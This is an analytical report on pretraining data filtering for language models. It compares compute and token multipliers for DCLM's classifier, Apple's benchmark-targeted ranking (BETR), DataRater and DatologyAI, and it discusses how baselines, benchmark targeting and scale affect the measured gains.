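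Some of these numbers are less certain than others. Apple's researchers trained ten copies of one model with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. The standard deviation was 0.44 points on PIQA, so the filter's half-point deficit there could easily be due to chance. On the ten-benchmark average it was only 0.24 points, and a shift of that size would change the multiplier of 4.8 by about 10% either way. The SciQ figure means little, because the unfiltered model gained only half a point from ten times as much text.

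MMLU is the biggest problem. It accounts for half of the 5-point lead in the average, and the multiplier on the other nine benchmarks is 3.5. The unfiltered model's 27.4% is barely above guessing, so its score had hardly begun to rise, and a straight line is a poor way to estimate when it passed 52.8%. When the score rises also depends on the training recipe. In the runs by Li and colleagues, a DCLM-Baseline model of about the same size, trained on almost the same number of tokens, got 38.3% where Apple's got 52.8%, and doubling its tokens raised its score to 50.8%. With that older recipe, the filter's lead at 140 billion tokens would probably have been much smaller, and so would the multiplier.

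### A shrinking gap

When training lengthens from 140 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, the filtered model's lead in average score shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.5, and its lead on MMLU shrinks from 25.4 points to 8.5. On HellaSwag, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the filtered model goes from ahead to slightly behind. It looks as if the filter's benefit is fading and, with longer training, filtering will soon do more harm than good.

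The exchange rate may have fallen, but the shrinking gap in scores doesn't prove it. Both curves flatten as the models improve, so they get closer vertically even if the horizontal distance between them stays the same. To check, we can calculate a second multiplier at a higher score, the unfiltered model's final 63.3. That model reached 63.3 with 1.4 trillion tokens. A straight line between the two filtered scores suggests that matching it takes about 560 billion filtered tokens, which gives a multiplier of 2.5, down from 4.8.

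Interpolating between two points exaggerates the fall if the real curves flatten, because they then lie above the straight lines. In that case, the unfiltered model reached 61.0 before 680 billion tokens, so 4.8 is too high, and the filtered model reached 63.3 before 560 billion, so 2.5 is too low. Correcting both errors would bring the figures closer together and could even make them equal. If one filtered token were always worth 3.5 unfiltered ones, the unfiltered curve would gain 5.0 points between 140 billion and 490 billion tokens, 2.3 points from there to 1.4 trillion, and 1.5 points from there to 4.9 trillion. That is an ordinary flattening curve, and it agrees with all four measured averages.

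So the average fits both a constant multiplier of 3.5 and one that halves when training increases tenfold. An unfiltered run of about 5 trillion tokens would distinguish them. It should score near 64.8 if the multiplier is constant and higher if it has fallen.

The individual benchmarks slightly favour a fall in the multiplier. If the multiplier is constant and above 1, a lead can narrow but can't become a deficit while scores are still rising. HellaSwag, the least noisy of the ten benchmarks, went from a lead of 0.9 points to a deficit of 0.1, with chance variation of perhaps 0.25 points in each gap. TriviaQA and WebQuestions moved the same way but are too noisy to be strong evidence. Apple's fitted curves, which cover many model sizes, put DCLM-Baseline's compute multiplier at 2.6 on the same ten-benchmark average.

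### Higher scores without better prediction

The usual explanation for why such a classifier works is that it finds web pages resembling text that developers want to train on but don't have enough of, such as OpenHermes. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, which first circulated as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. If the explanation is right, training on the selected pages should also make a model better at predicting the reference text, the source of the classifier's positive examples.

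They trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a large web crawl, and varied how much of the crawl the classifier kept. They used five reference sets in turn, including DCLM's combination of OpenHermes and ELI5. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But as the filter became stricter, loss on the reference text first fell and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy. In two cases, the strictest filters made models predict the reference text worse than a model trained with no filter.

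The explanation is in what the classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page in the reference text and p_web(x) the probability of finding it on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. To take an invented example, suppose chatty answers make up 30% of the reference text and 15% of the web, and worked science explanations make up 5% of the reference text and 0.5% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10. A strict filter keeps the science and drops the chat, although chat is six times as common in the reference text. The resulting model is good at a small part of the reference text and poor at the rest.

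Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenths and rose sharply on the lowest. The highest-scoring tenths were also the most similar to ARC-Easy, so even within its own reference set, the filter favours text that resembles the benchmarks. Importance sampling, a rival method that tries to match the whole reference set, gave lower loss than the classifier on OpenOrca, another set of instructions and answers, but also lower benchmark accuracy.

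The researchers also proposed a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should predict even the dirtier dataset better than a model trained on the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they deliberately made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents. But when they used a classifier to rank web text, models trained on higher-ranked pages were not consistently better at predicting lower-ranked ones. They conclude that this kind of filtering should be seen only as a way to align training text with the benchmarks.

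A defender of DCLM can reply that the reference text is a tool for finding useful pages, so a model doesn't need to be good at predicting OpenHermes. Li and colleagues chose the reference text because the resulting models answered questions better. If the filter drops the part of it that most resembles the ordinary web, that may be an improvement. The paper's new title and recommendations also favor this view, since they credit filtering with removing bad text at scale. Li and colleagues had already found weak evidence for it when they replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. The 22-test average rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline, so text with a better reputation was not better to train on once the web pages had been well filtered.

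Scale is another point in the filter's favour. The models whose loss rose had a twentieth as many parameters as Apple's and trained on about a seventeenth as many tokens as Apple's shorter runs, and their classifier was not fastText. Apple's researchers also tested their 1.4-trillion-token models on 39 further benchmarks, where the model averaged 46.3 with the filter and 44.2 without it. That lead was wider than on the main ten benchmarks, and it held in all five categories, from reading comprehension to symbolic problems. If the filter only improved scores on a few familiar benchmarks, the lead should have been smaller on the less familiar ones.

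Apple took the 39 benchmarks from the same suite that was used to develop the filter, which weakens that reply. Li and colleagues had assembled the suite of 53 benchmarks for the contest, and they used averages from it to guide their choice of OpenHermes and ELI5.

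## Apple's compute multipliers on ten benchmarks

Li and colleagues arrived at DCLM's filter by trial and error, guided by benchmark scores. Two of them, Jeffrey Li and Alex Fang, later co-wrote *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which instead selects pages for their similarity to benchmark questions, a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The researchers trained enough models to fit scaling curves for BETR, DCLM's filter, and no filter, and they report a compute multiplier for each filter on each of ten benchmarks.

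### Ranking pages by their best match

The researchers used an embedding model to turn each benchmark question, together with its answer, into a list of numbers. They did the same with 10 million web pages sampled from the pool, less than 0.1% of the total. The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, not the test questions used to score models. LAMBADA has no training set, so they used a third of its test passages instead and scored models on the rest.

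The method ranked all 10 million pages by similarity to each of more than 14,000 questions, then scored each page by its best rank for any question. To reach the top 10%, a page had to be among roughly the 200 closest pages to at least one question. Even the top pages were only moderately similar to the questions they matched, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Scoring pages by their best rank instead of their average rank raised the average score on the ten benchmarks from 58.2 to 62.2 for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. A good page on photosynthesis is irrelevant to nearly all of the 14,000 questions, so its average rank is poor.

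Comparing every page in the pool with every question would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a fastText classifier to separate the top 10% of the sample from the rest. They ran it over the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The classifier was right only about 75% of the time. A language model with 302 million parameters was right 82% of the time, but models trained on the data it selected scored slightly lower (61.6 against 62.2). The researchers have no explanation for this.

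Apple's researchers also checked whether the gains came from leaked test questions. Targeting the test questions instead of the training questions raised the average from 62.3 to 62.4. Skipping the step that deletes test questions from the web pages raised it from 62.3 to 62.5. Both differences are within the chance variation between identical runs.

BETR has two main versions. One targets the ten benchmarks on which the researchers report their multipliers, and the other targets 39 others. The paper calls them Target-Core and Target-Noncore, but this report uses BETR-10 and BETR-39, which are easier to remember.

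### From 53 training runs to one ratio

The researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets, more than 500 in total. The models had between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters and were trained on between 1.1 billion and 152 billion tokens. The largest took about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs to train.

For each dataset and benchmark, the researchers first measured every model's loss on the correct answers and fitted the standard scaling law to the results. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss to accuracy:

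Accuracy = c₁ / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + c₂

L is the loss and L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve. The constant c₂ is the accuracy of a very poor model, c₁ is how far accuracy can rise above c₂, and k sets the curve's steepness. The researchers fitted this curve separately for each dataset, because models trained on different datasets can have the same loss on a benchmark but different accuracy.

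The two fits together predict accuracy for any model size and number of tokens. For each compute budget, the researchers chose the model size with the lowest predicted loss on held-out pretraining text, giving a curve of accuracy against FLOPs for each dataset. They divided the accuracy range into bins and averaged each dataset's FLOPs within each bin. The compute multiplier is the baseline's FLOPs divided by the filtered dataset's FLOPs, averaged over the bins that both curves reach.

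In the usual MMLU format, a model has to pick the letter A, B, C or D, and small models stay near 25% until they learn to do this. The researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer, and the scores then rose smoothly. This avoids the near-guessing scores that made DCLM's token multiplier on MMLU unreliable, but the MMLU multipliers come from a slightly different test.

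The reported average multiplier of 10.4 is a fair summary for ARC-Easy, even though averaging over bins could hide a difference between short and long runs. If we assume 11 tokens per parameter, the published constants imply that on the Nemotron-CC pool, unfiltered text needs about 10 times the compute to match a BETR-10 model trained with 10^19 FLOPs. The ratio is about 12 at 10^20 FLOPs and 11 or 12 at 10^21.

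The ratio is steady over the measured range because filtering changed the curve in two ways that roughly cancel. It raised the exponent β from 0.36 to 0.50, which helps the filtered text in longer runs, but it also raised the estimated floor from 0.38 to 0.51 bits per byte, which hurts it. At 10^22 FLOPs the fitted constants give a multiplier of about 8, but that figure is uncertain because the matching baseline run would be about 13 times larger than the largest run in the fit, and the uncertainty intervals for the two floors overlap.

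### The multipliers

The researchers ran the comparison on two pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb (24 trillion tokens) and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (6.3 trillion). They also compared against Nemotron-CC-HQ, Nvidia's own selection of high-quality documents from Nemotron-CC. Each multiplier is relative to training on the whole pool.

| Benchmark | RefinedWeb: DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb: BETR-39 | RefinedWeb: BETR-10 | Nemotron: HQ | Nemotron: DCLM-Baseline | Nemotron: BETR-39 | Nemotron: BETR-10 |
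|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.7 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| SciQ | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| LAMBADA | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
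| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| WebQuestions | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Average | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Average, converted to tokens | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The average row gives 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline on RefinedWeb, which is close to the geometric mean of the figures above it. The arithmetic mean, which the row does not use, would be 3.7 because the two ARC benchmarks raise it. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very large ratios.

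BETR-10's compute multiplier over DCLM-Baseline is 1.8 on RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 2.1, about halfway between the two.

The paper gives no error bars for individual multipliers, and some must be very uncertain. On SciQ, for example, the fitted floor for unfiltered Nemotron-CC is effectively zero, so the training runs hardly constrained it. Differences as small as 5.7 versus 5.3 on that benchmark are probably not meaningful.

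The last row converts the average compute multiplier to a token multiplier by taking its square root, as a compute-optimal comparison requires. All of these filters except Nemotron-CC-HQ keep 10% of their pool, so they break even at a token multiplier of 10, or a compute multiplier of 100. The highest compute multiplier in the table is 17.9, so under this convention each of these 10% filters discards more training value than it adds. That loss matters only to developers who would otherwise use up the pool.

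The result is less one-sided if the model's size is fixed, because the baseline can then improve only by training on more tokens. BETR-10 averaged 62.3 after 140 billion tokens. The unfiltered pool averaged 56.0 after the same number and 63.3 after 1.4 trillion. The interpolation that gave DCLM-Baseline a token multiplier of 4.8 gives BETR-10 about 7, or 8 if we leave out MMLU. BETR-10 is therefore below break-even even on the ten benchmarks it targets.

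### What "no filter" already includes

Both baselines consist of text that other people had already cleaned, so the multipliers in the table measure only the effect of Apple's own filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* rebuilt the RefinedWeb pipeline and found that only 13% of Common Crawl's tokens survived it. If Apple's pool is similar, its filters keep the best tenth of that 13%, or a little over 1% of the original text.

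Nemotron-CC is even further from raw text. Nvidia removed near-duplicates across the whole dataset and had a language model rewrite many of the pages. The rewritten text comes to 1.9 trillion tokens, 30% of the dataset. Apple's researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens from different parts of it. The whole dataset gave an average score of 59.5, a better baseline than unfiltered RefinedWeb's 56.0. The rewriting accounts for the difference, since the original pages alone gave 55.6 and the rewritten text alone gave 60.6.

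A filter adds less when the unfiltered data is better. DCLM-Baseline's average multiplier falls from 2.6 on RefinedWeb to 1.9 on Nemotron-CC, and its ARC-Easy multiplier falls from 10.2 to 3.2. The method is nearly the same in both cases, but the researchers retrained the classifier for Nemotron-CC, using its pages as the negative examples. On LAMBADA, the multiplier instead rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, but there the unfiltered Nemotron-CC model scored lower than the unfiltered RefinedWeb model (65.9 against 71.2).

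BETR-10's average of 4.7 on both pools is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because the match is partly a coincidence. Its multipliers on both ARC benchmarks fell by about 40% on Nemotron-CC, while those on WebQuestions, SciQ and LAMBADA rose.

### Why school science gains most

ARC and MMLU have high multipliers with every filter on both pools, whereas WinoGrande's never exceeds 1.9. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* attributes this difference to how the useful text is distributed. The facts needed to answer science questions are concentrated in particular pages, which a filter can select. The grammar and common sense needed to resolve a pronoun appear in nearly all text, so filtering can't increase their share much.

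The explanation fits ARC and WinoGrande well, but two other results complicate it. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, not school knowledge, and its multiplier is close to 10 with BETR-10 but at most 1.2 with any other filter. Presumably the useful pages are practical instructions, which a filter selects only if it targets them. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test pure factual knowledge, yet their BETR-10 multipliers on RefinedWeb are only 3.0 and 1.3.

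An experiment with narrower filters suggests a reason. The researchers built ten more versions of BETR, each targeting a single benchmark, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from each. The TriviaQA version scored 48.8 on TriviaQA. BETR-10 scored 40.4 after the same amount of training, and training on ten times as many unfiltered tokens gave only 43.8. A filter can therefore find pages that help with TriviaQA, but trivia covers a huge range of subjects and needs a lot of text, and BETR-10 has to divide its 10% of tokens among ten benchmarks. School science needs less text, and the pages that help with ARC-Easy also help with ARC-Challenge, SciQ and MMLU.

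On eight of the ten benchmarks, including TriviaQA, the model trained on 140 billion tokens chosen for that benchmark alone beat the model trained on 1.4 trillion unfiltered tokens. The exceptions were MMLU and WinoGrande. On the other eight, a filter designed only for the benchmark can therefore achieve a token multiplier above 10, which is enough to break even.

These gains came with lower scores on some other benchmarks. The LAMBADA version scored 63.7 on ARC-Easy, compared with 72.3 for a model trained on unfiltered text. The ARC-Easy version scored 25.7 on TriviaQA, compared with 33.7 without a filter. Five of the ten single-benchmark versions had a lower average over the ten benchmarks than the model trained without a filter.

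### The cost on 39 other benchmarks

BETR-10 has a milder form of the same problem. The researchers tested 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on the 39 benchmarks BETR-10 does not target.

| Filter | RefinedWeb, ten benchmarks | RefinedWeb, 39 others | Nemotron-CC, ten benchmarks | Nemotron-CC, 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
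| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR-39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR-10 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

BETR-10 has the best average on its own ten benchmarks in both pools but falls behind DCLM-Baseline and BETR-39 on the others. On RefinedWeb, it does no better than unfiltered text on those other benchmarks, so its token multiplier there is about 1. It does worse than unfiltered text on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, scoring 20.8 against 22.5. On Nemotron-CC, it beats unfiltered text by 3.5 points on the other benchmarks but trails DCLM-Baseline by 1.9.

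BETR-39 is the fairer test of targeting because its design did not use the ten benchmarks with reported multipliers. Its average multipliers of 3.1 and 3.0 are higher than DCLM-Baseline's 2.6 and 1.9. But after 1.4 trillion tokens of RefinedWeb, it scores practically the same as DCLM-Baseline on both sets of benchmarks.

The researchers removed every benchmark that overlapped with the ten, but the 39 still include some similar ones. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions like ARC's, and a collection of *Jeopardy!* questions resembles TriviaQA's. This similarity may account for some of BETR-39's gains on ARC and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag and PIQA, BETR-39 does worse than no filter, with multipliers between 0.4 and 0.7. A PIQA multiplier of 0.4 means that a developer using BETR-39 would need two and a half times as much compute to get the same score as with no filter.

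No single tenth of the web seems to be best. BETR-39 and DCLM-Baseline share only 32% of the pages they select from RefinedWeb, yet the models trained on them score the same. The two versions of BETR share 47%, and their models have different strengths. A multiplier therefore depends on both the filter and the test, and very different selections of text can have the same multiplier.

### How much text to keep as compute grows

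All the multipliers so far come from keeping 10% of the tokens. To test whether 10% is the right amount, the researchers repeated the scaling experiment on Nemotron-CC with BETR-10 set to keep 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%.

The strictest filter was best for small budgets, and looser ones overtook it as compute grew. The 3% filter led up to about 10^21 FLOPs and the 10% filter around 10^22, and the fitted curves put 30% ahead beyond 10^23. The researchers summarise this with a power law:

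F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in FLOPs. Multiplying C by ten multiplies F by about 1.8. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 FLOPs and 22% at 10^23. The paper rounds these to 3% and 30%, the nearest settings it tested.

The 3% filter outperforms the 10% filter at lower compute but falls behind somewhere past 10^21 FLOPs, so its advantage is not a compute multiplier in Betker's sense of a gain that holds at every model scale.

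On RefinedWeb the best percentage to keep grows more slowly, with an exponent of 0.14, and reaches only 10% at 10^23 FLOPs. If we extend the two formulas, the best filter keeps everything at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs on Nemotron-CC and about 10^30 on RefinedWeb. Neither figure is a serious prediction, because rounding of the exponents alone could shift the first by a factor of ten and the second by more, and the researchers warn that a power law may not hold near 100%. It is still plausible that Nemotron-CC would reach that point first, because Nvidia had already removed duplicates and rewritten many weak pages, so the pages at the bottom of its pool should do less harm.

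Model size seems to matter more than length of training. When the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it for longer, the best percentage grew only as the number of tokens to the power 0.13, and the 30% filter was not the best choice at any budget below 10^24 FLOPs. In compute-optimal training, tokens grow as the square root of compute. If the two effects simply multiply, longer training would account for about 0.065 of the exponent of 0.25, or about a quarter, and larger models for the rest. A larger model can apparently learn from mediocre pages that would hinder a smaller one.

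Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them also at Apple, looked for the same pattern by varying how much text an ordinary quality classifier kept, at several model sizes and training lengths. They saw no clear trend in the best percentage to keep once they allowed for noise. They suggest that the BETR results differ because they rely on extrapolation.

The criticism is right about the upper end of the law. The researchers fitted their curves to runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the recommendation to keep 30% at 10^23 FLOPs is entirely an extrapolation. The switch from 3% to 10% is better supported because it falls within the range of the training runs.

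However, the null result is weak evidence against that switch. Nait Saada and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, on 120 billion tokens, using about 9 × 10^20 FLOPs. Between their smallest and largest runs, the Nemotron-CC formula predicts that the best percentage rises from about 2% to 7%, and the RefinedWeb formula predicts a rise from about 3% to 5%. A shift that small would be easy to miss in noisy benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues also used different classifiers and a different pool.

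All of these curves assume an unlimited supply of text. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, while production models train on 15 trillion or more. For compute-optimal training, the recommended share of the pool has enough tokens up to about 10^25 FLOPs. Developers who train small models for a long time run out much sooner. For a 6.6-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, the fixed-size formula gives a recommended share of about 13% of Nemotron-CC, or 850 billion tokens. The model would have to train on that text about 18 times, and the experiments behind the formula never repeated any text.

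## How the baseline sets the number in DataRater and DatologyAI's results

In Apple's study, DCLM's filter had a lower multiplier on Nemotron-CC than on RefinedWeb, but those pools differ in more than cleanliness. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied one method to three datasets that had already been cleaned to different degrees. The method saved almost half the training compute on one dataset and very little on another.

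### Learning a filter from its effect on training

Most filters start from somebody's idea of good text, such as a school lesson or a helpful answer. DataRater, developed at Google DeepMind, learns from training itself which text is useful. Its scorer is a small model with 50 million parameters that reads a passage x and gives it a score φ(x). Within each batch of passages, the scores become weights that add up to 1:

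w(x) = e^φ(x) / Σ e^φ(x′)

A second model, the inner model, then takes a training step in which each passage counts in proportion to its weight. The researchers measure the inner model's loss on held-out text, calculate how that loss would have changed under slightly different weights, and adjust the scorer to lower the loss.

In the simplest case, a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the calculation reduces to

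∂L/∂w(x) = −ε g_held-out · g(x)

L is the held-out loss and ε is the learning rate. The vector g(x) gives the rate at which the loss on passage x changes with each of the model's parameters, and g_held-out gives the same for the held-out text. The product is positive when both texts push the parameters in similar directions, so the scorer learns to favour passages that lower the held-out loss when the inner model trains on them. Calian and colleagues worked backwards through two steps instead of one. They used eight inner models with 400 million parameters each and restarted them periodically, so that the scorer was trained using models at different stages of learning.

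The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the scorer's target was the whole dataset, including its junk, rather than a benchmark. The passages it scored lowest included wrongly encoded text, scanning errors, tables of numbers and private login keys.

Models trained on filtered text predicted unfiltered held-out text better than models trained without a filter, on all three datasets and at all four model sizes. Nait Saada and colleagues had proposed a similar quality test, which the classifier-ranked web text they examined did not consistently pass. DataRater has an advantage on this test because the researchers trained its scorer specifically for it.

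### The same method on three datasets

C4 is the cleanest of the three datasets, and C4/noclean is a less filtered version of it. The third, the Pile, contains many kinds of text, including legal documents, and Calian and colleagues treat it as the least filtered. They chose how much of each dataset to discard by testing five rates with a 50-million-parameter model. The best rate was 10% for C4, 50% for C4/noclean and 75% for the Pile.

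Calian and colleagues then trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 25 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and counted the steps the filtered model needed to reach the unfiltered model's final result. They charted the savings after subtracting the compute used to run the scorer. Only the largest, 46.6%, also appears in the text. We can only infer which tests the other figures belong to from their order on the chart, but the inferred matches fit the final scores well.

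Filling a batch with the best quarter of the Pile means scoring four passages for each one kept. Scoring a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the scorer, and training on one takes about 6 per parameter of the model, so scoring adds about 7% to the compute for each step. The same calculation gives 3% for C4/noclean and 2% for C4. The table uses these estimates to recover the share of training steps.

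| Starting text | Test | Compute needed, with scoring | Steps needed (estimate) | Token multiplier (estimate) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | HellaSwag | 53% | 50% | 2.0 | 4 |
| The Pile | Wikipedia loss | 67% | 63% | 1.6 | 4 |
| The Pile | Held-out loss | 72% | 68% | 1.5 | 4 |
| C4/noclean | HellaSwag | 60% | 58% | 1.7 | 2 |
| C4/noclean | Wikipedia loss | 85% | 82% | 1.2 | 2 |
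| C4/noclean | Held-out loss | 78% | 75% | 1.3 | 2 |
| C4 | HellaSwag | 88% | 86% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| C4 | Wikipedia loss | undefined | undefined | undefined | 1.1 |
| C4 | Held-out loss | 93% | 92% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On every test, the saving is smaller when the starting text is cleaner. None of the multipliers for the Pile or C4/noclean reaches break-even. The C4 multipliers come close, but only because the filter discards so little. The 1.2 comes from a half-point gain on HellaSwag, which could easily be due to chance.

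The entry is undefined because filtering made the model worse. The filtered C4 model finished with a Wikipedia loss of 2.97, while the unfiltered one finished at 2.95. The filtered model never reached 2.95, so there was no step to count. The multiplier is below 1, and measuring it would require training the filtered model for longer or finding when the unfiltered model passed 2.97. The gap in loss between the unfiltered models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters suggests a compute multiplier of about 0.85. Leaving such cases blank is reasonable on a chart, but an average of the remaining entries would be too high.

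A large saving also doesn't mean the filtered dataset is good. The model trained on unfiltered C4/noclean scored 35.0% on HellaSwag, and DataRater's filtering raised this to 36.9%. The model trained on ordinary C4, which was cleaned only with hand-written rules, scored 50.3%. The filtering that gave a 40% saving on C4/noclean therefore closed only about an eighth of the HellaSwag gap to C4.

### Whether the saving lasts in larger models

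Calian and colleagues report compute savings only for their largest model. For the smaller models they give final scores, which we can use to estimate the savings roughly. At each size, we can measure how far the filter moves a model's score towards that of the next larger unfiltered model, and convert that distance into compute.

| Starting text | 50 million parameters | 150 million | 400 million |
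|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| C4/noclean | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| C4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These are compute multipliers for held-out loss, with model size and training tokens growing together. There is no larger model to compare with the 1-billion-parameter one, but if we extend the trend between the last two sizes, its multiplier is about 1.4 on the Pile and 1.3 on C4/noclean. On HellaSwag the multiplier stays near 2 at 150 million and 400 million parameters on both datasets. (The smallest models barely beat guessing.)

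Calian and colleagues conclude that the filter works across model sizes, and it improved the result in 73 of their 84 comparisons. More than half of the exceptions were on C4. But the improvement in loss shrinks as models get larger, and the largest model they tested is tiny by current standards.

The best share to discard was the same at all four model sizes, whereas Apple's researchers found that it falls as compute grows. The largest DataRater run used nearly 400 times as much compute as the smallest, and over that range Apple's formulas predict that the share worth keeping grows two- to fourfold. A twofold increase might not show up with only five settings to choose from, but a fourfold increase should have.

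### DatologyAI's 7.7 and 3.4

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, published the results of its web-text pipeline in November 2024. Its *Technical Deep-Dive* describes the starting pool as RedPajama v1, an open dataset of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Removing exact duplicates reduced the pool from 1.2 trillion tokens to 774 billion. The company turned 540 billion of these into a training set of 180 billion by combining several kinds of filter, changing the mix of sources and having language models rephrase some of the text. Rephrasing later became the basis of its BeyondWeb dataset.

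DatologyAI trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens of each dataset and averaged each model's accuracy over 15 benchmarks. It then found how early in training the model trained on its own data reached the final score of each competing model. The table gives the resulting speed-ups, which are also token multipliers because the model size is fixed. The columns show results for prompts with five solved examples and with none.

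| Compared with | Five examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama v1, without duplicates | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The curated data is the same in every row, but one curated token is worth from 2.8 to 9.1 baseline tokens. In a shorter companion post, DatologyAI reports the five-example figure for DCLM as 3.3, but this difference from the table is trivial compared with the effect of changing the baseline.

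The 7.7 compares the curated text with RedPajama, the pool it came from, so it measures what the pipeline added. The 3.4 compares it with DCLM-Baseline, a finished dataset made from a different pool. DCLM-Baseline contains only web pages, while RedPajama also has books and code, so some of the advantage may come from the source text. The 3.4 is still the relevant figure for a customer who would otherwise download DCLM-Baseline. The 7.7 is less relevant to anyone with a better alternative to RedPajama, which was one of the weakest of the six public datasets in the comparison.

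The 7.7 multiplier exceeds the apparent break-even value of 3, unlike most of the multipliers for Apple's and DataRater's filters. But some of the 180 billion tokens were new text from a language model, and others were repeated copies of pages that resembled a target dataset, so dividing 180 by 540 does not give the true fraction of text retained. DatologyAI also trained its filters on reference text from the same domains as its benchmarks. It checked for leaked test questions and limited the repetition, but the 15 benchmarks were still not a neutral test.

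In another experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 53.1% after 60 billion curated tokens and 51.1% after 600 billion tokens of RedPajama. The multiplier at 53.1% is therefore above 10. DatologyAI concludes that curation "raises the ceiling" on what a model can achieve, but a single run that stopped at 600 billion tokens cannot show that the model trained on unfiltered data would never catch up.

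All of these are a vendor's own measurements, and there appears to be no independent replication. The company repeated most of its training runs with different random seeds, but the 2.7-billion-parameter RedPajama baseline behind the 7.7 figure was a single run. It describes the types of method it used but not the full recipe, and it gives no figure for the cost of curation. Its chief executive, Ari Morcos, said in a 2026 conference talk that commercial incentives discourage companies from publishing valuable curation methods, according to notes on the talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

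DatologyAI has since claimed larger savings on multilingual text. *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026), by the company's own team, reports "competitive" accuracy with 4 to 10 times less training compute than strong public baselines. "Competitive" is a looser standard than equal accuracy. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, used the company's 20-trillion-token corpus for part of its training. That suggests confidence in the data, but it was not a controlled test.

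### A 44% saving in loss and a 70% saving on a benchmark

Savings measured by loss differed from savings measured by accuracy in DataRater's results, and the same is true in a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether each passage of C4 contained informative material for training, and scored the passage by the probability of the answer "yes". They kept the highest-scoring 60% and used it to train an 800-million-parameter T5 model, an older design in which one half of the network processes the input text and the other half generates the output.

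To match a model trained on all of C4, a model trained on the filtered data needed 44% less training as measured by perplexity on text the researchers call high-quality, 50% less on SuperGLUE and 70% less on GLUE. SuperGLUE and GLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, which the model took after further training on them. As token multipliers, these savings are 1.8, 2.0 and 3.3. DataRater's savings were also larger on HellaSwag than on either measure of loss, for each starting dataset.

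The GLUE figure is the least reliable because GLUE scores barely change with the training data, so a tiny improvement looks like a large saving in tokens. Sachdeva and colleagues' model trained on all of C4 scored 88.2, while the one they trained for about 28 passes over a random tenth of C4 scored 88.4.

Repetition also affects what the 44% means. C4 has 184 billion tokens and each full run used 524 billion, so the baseline model trained on the text almost three times. The filtered model matched it after about 290 billion tokens, also a little under three passes over its smaller dataset. On this test, the selected 60% was therefore worth about as much as the whole of C4, and the multiplier of 1.8 is close to the break-even value of 1.7.

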